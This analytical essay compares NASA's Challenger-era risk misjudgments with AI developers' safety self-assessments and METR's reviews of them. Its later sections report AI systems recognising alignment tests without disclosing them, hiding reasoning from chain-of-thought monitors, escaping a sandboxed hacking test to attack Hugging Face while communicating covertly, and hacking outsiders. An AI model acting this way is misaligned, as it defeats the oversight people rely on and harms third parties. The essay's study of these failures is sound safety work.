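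Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." His team couldn't prove that the booster would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out at the hearing that nobody could have, since five of the joints held even on the day of the accident. The engineers could not win the argument once the managers had asked for proof of danger instead of proof of safety.

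NASA officials defended their scepticism by saying that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. They had a point, because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't put a number on the effect of cold. But everyone had looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was much more common in the cold. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison.

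It also found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The top launch officials never heard about the argument. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F recommendation.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident, Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

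He recorded who gave each estimate of the chance that the shuttle's main engines, which were separate from the boosters, would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

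Technical training alone did not prevent optimism. The manufacturer's engineers estimated the risk as 33 times lower than the customer's engineers did, and the outsider's estimate was the highest.

NASA's range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of other solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring a mature design's failure rate slightly below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. They argued that with people on board, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

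Mulloy's 24 successful flights could not show whether the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 or, as management held, 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or 79 percent, at the first rate and 99.98 percent at the second, so a record without losses was likely either way. Someone who started out undecided between the two figures should have moved only to about 56 percent in favour of management's. By the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a loss rule out little more than a loss rate above 1 in 8, and NASA would have needed about 300,000 such flights to support its own figure.

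NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before it retired the fleet in 2011. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more was about one in a million. Under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it was 39 percent. The risk wasn't constant, because NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, but the record fits the engineers' estimate far better.

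### Repeated success read as proof

Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on some flights before Challenger, but NASA took the success of those flights as evidence of safety. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. He especially criticized NASA's claim of a "safety factor of three". Gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius, and tests suggested that the ring would fail only if the damage went all the way. But the design allowed for no burning, so any burning meant that the engineers did not understand the joint. He wrote that a new bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under the expected load.

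In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". People see something that breaks their own rules, find a reason to tolerate it, and then judge the next case by the tolerated level. Her explanation differs from the popular one, in which managers knowingly gambled to stay on schedule. According to PSNet (2005), a US patient safety site, she looked beyond schedule pressure to knowledge scattered among groups that kept things to themselves, and to a culture that explained away unwanted results. Removing a deadline wouldn't fix either of these problems.

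NASA repeated the pattern with Columbia. Pieces of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank on many flights, and in 2003 one hit Columbia's wing at launch. The damage caused the shuttle to break up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan recalled that a few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

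Reviewers should treat operating experience as evidence, including failures that did not lead to disaster. Seven of the 24 space shuttle flights before the Challenger accident came back with damage in the joints between booster segments. NASA recorded all seven as successes, but the damage was a reason to raise the risk estimate. A developer that reports a year of use without a catastrophe should also report how often a safeguard failed and something else prevented the harm.

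### Launch dates and revenue

The drawbacks of a delay are certain and visible to everyone. A launch with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster goes well 99 times out of 100, and each time the person who approved it looks right. Someone who orders a delay can almost never show that it prevented anything. Even managers who care a lot about safety will therefore see approval rewarded far more often than delay.

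When engineers can't meet strict criteria in time, Feynman wrote, people also alter the criteria, subtly and with apparently logical arguments. His example was the turbine blades in the main engines. NASA seems to have begun with a civil aviation rule that two samples must each run without failure for twice the approved time, with a cracked blade counted as a failure. When cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the factor of two. It also came to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Challenger was due to fly with an engine very close to the limit.

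Feynman suggested two reasons for NASA management's figure of 1 in 100,000 for the risk of losing a shuttle. NASA may have wanted to impress the government to keep its funding, or its managers may have sincerely believed the number. The estimate is equally wrong in both cases, but penalties for lying would help only in the first.

### Rivals

Competition makes delay more expensive, because customers and investors may go elsewhere. It also gives a company another argument for release, since many safety policies let a developer consider the risk that rivals already cause.

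Rivalry would make the estimates attached to released products too low even if every developer were unbiased. Suppose five companies have similar models whose risk is above the limit, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its model is below it. The chance that at least one company makes this mistake and releases its model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The public would then see only mistaken safety cases, and the other companies could point out that the danger is already on the market. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this effect the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016.

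Something similar can happen inside one company. If staff retest a borderline model after each small change and stop as soon as it passes, the last result is more likely than the earlier ones to be due to luck, so a reviewer should ask for all the results.

### Self-serving bias

People also tend to reach conclusions that suit them without noticing. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published a test of this. They gave pairs of students the same documents from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and the two bargained over a settlement. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy to give them a reason to be objective.

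When students learned their roles before reading the documents, the riders' guesses were on average about $18,600 higher than the drivers'. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and the share of pairs that failed to settle dropped from 28 percent to 6 percent. Most of the bias therefore seems to enter while people take in the evidence. A developer's staff always know whose product they are testing, so they are like the students who learned their roles first.

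The same researchers found that warning students about the bias did not make their guesses more objective, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failures to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent. The students were playing for small sums, and a safety review is much longer and more technical, but the result is a good reason to require the people who write a safety case to list its weak points too.

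NASA had a separate group test the shuttle's software by acting as a hostile customer and looking for faults. Both the programmers and the testers treated any error found during this testing as very serious, and they had found only about six. Feynman saw no sign there of the gradual self-deception he had found with the boosters and engines, although the software group worked for the same agency. Management had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they were expensive and the software had a good record.

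### What developers choose to test and report

Someone can mislead without stating anything false by choosing which questions to ask. The best measurements of this come from medicine, where companies pay for many trials of their own products. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues drew on 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to conclude in its favour.

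The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks of quality, so sloppy methods don't explain the gap in results. A sponsor can make its drug look better by testing it against a weak dose of a competitor's, picking outcomes that are likely to improve, or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the gap may be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

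The review is weaker evidence about side effects. The sponsored studies were 37 percent more likely to report favourable results on harm, but the margin of error ran from 36 percent less likely to almost three times as likely. This uncertainty matters less for AI because much of a developer's safety case consists of claims that its safeguards work, which are closer to claims that a drug works. Drug companies also have to register most trials in advance, so outsiders can notice when results are unreported, whereas AI developers have no comparable registry.

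Information also gets lost on its way up an organisation. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol's analysis of the O-rings reached Mulloy's level as an 18-page briefing, which included the finding that low temperature had made leaks more likely. When it reached the top review at NASA headquarters, it was a single chart that rated the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature. This could happen without anyone lying, because each person only had to shorten the document and keep the conclusion.

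### Evidence from AI companies

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety tests. According to Storyboard18, the newspaper's eight sources said that staff had recently received only a few days to check new models and that testing had become less rigorous. OpenAI was about to release o3, was trying to stay ahead of competitors such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and had just secured $40 billion from investors.

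The Financial Times contrasted this with GPT-4, which testers had for six months before its release in 2023. One of them recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the testing. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly through automated tests. Both accounts may be accurate. Automation speeds up tests people have already thought of, but it helps much less in finding abilities nobody knew to look for. The sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but there were eight of them, which is a lot for one story.

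Several former safety staff at these companies have since publicly criticized their priorities. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, left in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

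David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, led the writing of the company's own safety reports. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he oversaw them for 12 launches and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the company's culture was broken. Under what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as models became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports. As far as he knew, he had not met a colleague in three and a half years who had experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

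OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company works to keep its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. For example, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, five days before the essay appeared. The company's head of safety systems reportedly said that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive.

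That cancellation is evidence that schedule pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. But the tests had given a clearly bad result, and such pressure causes most of its harm when results are ambiguous, as Thiokol's were on the night before Challenger's launch.

Current and former OpenAI employees disagreed about Robinson's essay, according to quotations collected on thezvi. An employee who posts as "roon" called iterative deployment a massive success, and argued that if it has now become too dangerous to continue, the company will have learned that by doing it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted having helped to spread the idea. He thinks the trouble starts when a company ships a product with flaws it already knows about, which speeds up sales but not learning. NASA likewise kept flying with O-ring damage it knew about, and learned very little from each flight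 because it had already decided that the damage was acceptable.

Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI employee, called Robinson's main point, that AI companies haven't adopted enough professional safety engineering, "substantial and correct". His agreement carries more weight than a critic's would because he had reason to defend his employer. But people who resign in protest are a biased sample, since satisfied employees don't write essays about leaving, and Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. This evidence doesn't prove that any one of the 12 reports understated a risk, but it makes it likely that their writers worked under the pressures that distorted NASA's estimates.

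### Incentives that push the other way

Companies also have reasons not to understate a risk. A disaster can ruin a company's reputation, and at Thiokol, Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that without a timely solution to the O-ring problem NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor. This pressure works best when failures are frequent and customers can see them. An AI company whose model often makes embarrassing mistakes will lose business quickly, but a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe has no effect on sales in the 99 cases where the catastrophe doesn't happen.

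Liability works in a similar way, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. The victims of a very large disaster would therefore bear part of the cost. Liability can also make self-assessments worse. A written estimate that a product has a 1 in 100 chance of killing thousands of people would be evidence against the company in a lawsuit, so its lawyers may prefer a word such as "low".

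Securities law is more useful, at least for making companies mention a risk. Under US law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the offering document left out an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's filing to sell shares brought it under this rule. But a company protects itself by listing every danger it can think of, and it usually doesn't have to say how likely each one is. Investors also care about the company's losses, which may be small compared with the damage to everyone else.

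### Do AI companies exaggerate the danger?

Some critics think developers tend to overstate risk. In their view, a company that calls its model dangerous advertises the model's power to customers and encourages regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats a technology's advertising. The critics' favourite example is GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

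A company can exaggerate the hazard its model poses and still understate the residual risk. The most profitable message is that the model is powerful enough to break into well-defended networks and that the company's safeguards have made it fit to sell. Critics are right that talk of danger can sell a product, and a reviewer shouldn't take a company's most dramatic claims on trust. But the incentive to exaggerate the hazard doesn't prevent the company from being too optimistic about its safeguards.

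For the strongest recent models, developers' claims about ability have also held up under outside testing. AISI, for example, found that Astra took over its hardest simulated network in every run it completed. OpenAI's warning about Astra led to delayed training, a later release and extra computing costs, which makes the warning more credible than a press release would be.

For each sentence of a self-assessment, a reviewer can ask what the company gains if people believe it. OpenAI's admission that Astra had become harder to monitor made the release harder to justify, so a reviewer has little reason to discount it. OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk allowed the sale to go ahead, so a reviewer should check that judgment most closely for a risk estimate that has drifted down.

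## How AI developers' own assessments have held up

The loss of two shuttles eventually showed whose estimate of the risk was closer. Nobody can check AI developers' estimates of catastrophic risk this way, because no AI model has caused a catastrophe. But every estimate depends on smaller claims, such as that a filter is running, and later evidence has contradicted several of them.

A developer can reach a wrong conclusion, or one that nobody has refuted but that its evidence is too weak to support. It can also fail to examine the question that mattered, in which case its assessment contains no bad argument for a reviewer to find.

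Most of the outside checks so far have come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that it runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. METR reads confidential evidence, and the developer can remove confidential details from what METR publishes.

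| Self-assessment | Developer's conclusion | What came out later | How it held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk very low, but not fully negligible | Outside reviewers agreed, after their questions led Anthropic to correct a premise | Conclusion stands |
| Anthropic, February 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk very low, but not negligible | Outside reviewers agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Conclusion stands, with weak support in places |
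| Anthropic, February 2026: automated research | Risk very low | Outside reviewers agreed, but because of other evidence | Right conclusion, badly supported |
| Anthropic, February 2026: existing types of chemical and biological weapons | Risk very low, but not negligible | Filters had been off for contractors, and Anthropic changed the rating to low | Unnoticed gap that made the conclusion wrong |
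| Anthropic, August 2026: misalignment | Risk low | Outside reviewers' best guess was the same, but they found the evidence far from adequate | Probably right, badly supported |
| Anthropic, August 2026: automated research | Risk low, and research not yet twice as fast | Outside reviewers agreed about the risk, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold | Risk rating stands, but the statement about speed was too reassuring |
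| OpenAI, July 2026: isolation of a hacking test | Agents would stay inside the test | The agents broke into Hugging Face | Wrong assumption |

### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 covered sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, including slowing down safety research, planting flaws in code for later models to exploit, and escaping from the company's computers. Bowman and colleagues were reassured mainly by the limits of Opus 4, which was unreliable on complex tasks longer than tens of minutes and could not reliably hide what it was doing. They also thought it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

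In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that all nine sabotage routes contributed little risk. Its main doubt concerned reasoning the model doesn't write down. Monitors look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought. If training has penalised a model for writing such things, it may learn to leave them out without behaving any better, and a chain of thought that shows no bad intentions is then much weaker evidence that the model has none.

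The reviewers gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

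Nothing since then has contradicted the "very low" rating for Opus 4. But outsiders had already questioned the report behind that rating for two months, so we can't infer much from its record about assessments that nobody outside the company has questioned. The wrong answer also concerned Anthropic's own training process, which the company could check more easily than anything else in the report.

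Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exercise had led Anthropic to change its training to make models' reasoning easier to monitor, but the same problem came back. thezvi's review of the August 2026 Risk Report has a heading about exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot". Other headings cover training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

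### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic could rely less on its model's limits when assessing risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026) described Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding and other work that it did on its own. The company rated the sabotage risk as very low but not negligible, in almost the same words it had used for a much weaker model.

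METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and agreed with that rating, but its objections to the argument were more serious than in 2025. It was concerned that the alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour, might have missed problems because the model recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. The first concern is well founded, because the same model usually recognised AISI's tests without disclosing it.

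The reviewers added that they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. NASA relied on the same kind of evidence before Challenger, and such evidence is even weaker if a model might wait for a better opportunity to cause a catastrophe. The rating was probably right, but a reviewer deciding before the launch would not have had this part of the evidence for it.

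### Automated research in February 2026

The February Risk Report also covered the risk that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between nations or people lose control of it. Anthropic rated this risk as very low. It judged that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research in any key field, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as negative when summarising the results. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. The reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the rating on Anthropic's evidence alone. They accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since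 the model's release, including their own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

Counting a missing answer as a "no" is a small mistake, but one answer can matter in a small survey. The mistake presumably also favoured the conclusion, since the survey was meant to show what the model could not do. Anyone who compared the summary with the original replies could have found it.

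The more important criticism was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially well before it replaced researchers, and that this could be dangerous too. METR's investigation later in the year found such a speed-up. Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at nearly twice the earlier rate since October 2025, and staff attributed the faster research mainly to AI assistance. Some of the speed-up was therefore probably under way when Anthropic published its February rating, although METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

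The "very low" rating held up because the acceleration hadn't yet led to anything catastrophic, but the reasoning behind it had left out what was about to happen.

### The filters that did not run

In the same February report, Anthropic said there was a very low but not negligible risk that individuals or small groups would use Claude to make existing types of chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards it listed included filters that check conversations as they happen and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions", meaning people who could use the model without those filters.

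The filters had in fact been off since May 2025 for about 50,000 contractors, whom Anthropic pays through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate their answers. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging on the platforms they used until April 2026. No system passed suspicious conversations to a reviewer, so staff would have had to search the raw transcripts to find them.

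Anthropic admitted in August that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It added in a footnote that one of the vendors could probably have hired such a person, for instance to do red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses).

To see whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, scan every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

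That conclusion is plausible, but the search was weakest where Anthropic had located the danger. If an attacker's easiest way in was a red-teaming job, the red-teaming transcripts mattered most, and staff read only 30 of the 378. By the 3/n rule, finding no misuse in 30 transcripts is consistent with misuse in up to about 10 percent of the full set, or 38 transcripts. A few people could have read all 378 in a few days, though that might not have settled the matter, because an attacker with that job would ask the same questions as an honest colleague.

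Anthropic then changed its February rating from very low to low, saying the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Reviewers could not have found this omission by checking the February report's arguments, because those were about the filters, and the filters worked where they were switched on. A reviewer would have needed a list of every route to the model and to ask for proof that the filter ran on each one. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research, so it had no reason to look for the omission.

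A related failure came to light in April 2026, when Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access, without the blocking filters for biology, to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had meant only for selected partners. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and found that nobody had taken the model itself or any customer data.

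Anthropic rightly concluded that the filter gap makes it more likely that other gaps of the same kind exist. The February rating assumed a safeguard that was missing for 50,000 people. The correction was only one step, from very low to low, but the error should also reduce Anthropic's confidence in its other ratings.

### The August 2026 rating of misalignment

The Next Web reports that senior Anthropic staff argued both for and against the company's August 2026 decision to raise its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

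Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it look for anything that a draft section of its safety report misrepresented or left out. The model took 24 minutes and rated the section as candid on the whole, but made three criticisms. It called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports", and noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, instead of summarising it. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, and published the report anyway. A model's favourable review of its own maker's safety claims is weak evidence, but these criticisms are more useful because Anthropic could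 check them and accepted them.

METR published its own assessment on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described Anthropic's case as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

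Both halves of that heading are accurate, but the second half won't stay accurate for long. If a rating is low because the models can't yet do much harm, it will stop being true as they improve, whatever happens to the safeguards. Anthropic already had an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

By August Anthropic had also come to accept one of METR's 2025 criticisms, that it overstated how far it could rule out models recognising its alignment tests. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its August report that models may recognise these tests more consistently, and understand how people monitor them better, than researchers believe.

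Anthropic was less careful in a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The letter attributed them to a configuration mistake and not to misaligned goals. This explanation was more comfortable for the company because a configuration mistake is easier to fix, but Anthropic later walked it back. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, included the letter in a list of complaints that thezvi reproduced. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it could have been handled better.

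### How fast AI speeds up Anthropic's own research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one.) In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2.

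The confidential version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. Using numbers in the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

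METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff worked on the assessment for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the supporting figures. Progress on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, the reviewers wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

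They attributed most of the speed-up to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They also said they could be overstating the change, because it may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than the benchmarks recorded.

In METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but attributed the investigation to colleagues, concluded from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy that the models had already crossed it.

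Anthropic's statement was literally true if the factor was 1.97, and the company had some reason to think it was lower. But an estimate this close to the threshold, with an error margin this wide, can't show whether the company had reached it. In the same document, Anthropic raised the rating in response to uncertainty about misalignment, but despite its uncertainty about acceleration, it reported that it had not reached the threshold. Reaching it would have brought burdensome obligations. OpenAI's rule is to treat a model as over a threshold when tests can't rule that out, which would have led to the opposite conclusion.

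Five days after METR's papers came out, Anthropic announced in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic was not admitting that the August statement had been wrong. But the same version of the policy was in force in August, and with a private estimate just under 2 and stronger models in development, Anthropic already had good reason to expect a doubling then.

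On the day the findings appeared, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also accepted that Anthropic had made METR's work harder to check by removing so much evidence. The company had removed most of what the reviewers found most informative because it might help competitors go faster. Although that concern is reasonable, the removals mean that the public can compare the August wording with METR's judgment but not with the data behind either.

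### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI publishes long system cards, but they make fewer claims that later events could contradict, since even a serious incident might be consistent with a claim to "sufficiently minimize" risk. The clearest test of an OpenAI self-assessment therefore concerns the company's assumption that its tests could not hurt anyone outside them.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on a hacking test in an isolated environment. The agents escaped, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and attacked Hugging Face's systems over several days. Hundreds of agents eventually took part, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

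Isolation is a safeguard, so a safety case would have had to give evidence that it would hold. That evidence would have needed to cover agents that are good at hacking, since the test was meant to measure that ability. OpenAI's framework didn't require such a case because it listed models undermining their own safeguards only as a danger to study.

The duration of the attack is more troubling than the escape. A well-designed test can have a flaw, but someone should notice within hours that hundreds of agents are working on a target outside the test environment. The attack lasted for days, which suggests that OpenAI relied so much on the isolation that it did too little to check whether it had failed.

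OpenAI's more recent tests do cover this kind of behaviour. According to its account of how it measures alignment, the test categories for its GPT-6.2 models include attacking infrastructure outside the authorised task and obeying unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI says it often creates such tests after finding a way that a model fails. This is sensible, but it means a good score is evidence about failures OpenAI already knew about. The company acknowledges that it can't put a model in every possible environment, and that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

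The company and the UK AI Security Institute probably both built their tests for weaker models and kept using the same assumptions. Commercial wishful thinking doesn't fully explain the breach, because the institute sells nothing, yet Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of the institute's tests in the same month.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Little of what the other large developers publish could be scored in this way. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of agents operating inside these companies in ways their developers did not intend. Google and Meta deserve some credit for taking part, but the assessment was METR's, so it doesn't show how well they judge their own risks.

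METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments. The list does not include xAI, the developer of the Grok models.

A company's risk assessments can be scored only if it publishes a dated statement of how much risk remains, lists the safeguards it is counting on, and revisits the statement later. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues knew of no comparable document from another developer. In August 2026, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything like Anthropic's account of failures in its own safeguards. Outsiders have no record from which to judge the safety cases that go to Google DeepMind's councils or the residual risk assessments that Meta's framework calls for.

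### Which way the errors ran

Six specific errors stand out:

- Anthropic told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its models' reasoning.
- It counted a missing survey answer as a negative.
- It credited filters that were off for 50,000 people.
- It wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, when its private estimate was too close to tell.
- It blamed hacking incidents on a configuration mistake.
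- OpenAI relied on isolation that failed.

All six errors made the situation look safer than it was. If errors were equally likely to go either way, this would happen only once in 64 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because the errors are not independent and five of them come from one company. People also look harder for understated risks than for overstated ones. A developer that overestimates a danger loses time and some sales, but no incident exposes the mistake. Anthropic may have made an error of this kind when it raised its misalignment rating, since it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

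People with no product to sell also underestimated the pace of progress, so commercial bias is not the only explanation for low estimates. thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of the companies, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A reviewer should therefore expect estimates to lag behind the models even without commercial bias, and make a further allowance for the developer's incentives.

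Developers' overall risk ratings have held up better than the statements supporting them. METR, an outside reviewer, accepted every rating of catastrophic risk it examined, and only one later changed, by one step. But METR's agreement is a weaker test than it seems, because its reviewers started from the developer's evidence and, for Opus 4.6, relied partly on the fact that nothing had gone wrong yet. Anthropic's ratings are also too loosely defined for a reviewer to refute easily.

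The errors suggest where a reviewer's time is best spent. METR found the weak survey by reading carefully and the wrong answer about training by asking a second question. The two failures with the greatest potential for harm, the missing filters and the broken isolation, occurred where the developer believed a safeguard was working and had not checked. Developers are usually cautious about doubts they already have. They raise a rating or delay a model when tests are ambiguous, as OpenAI did with Astra, but they can't add a margin for a gap they don't know about.

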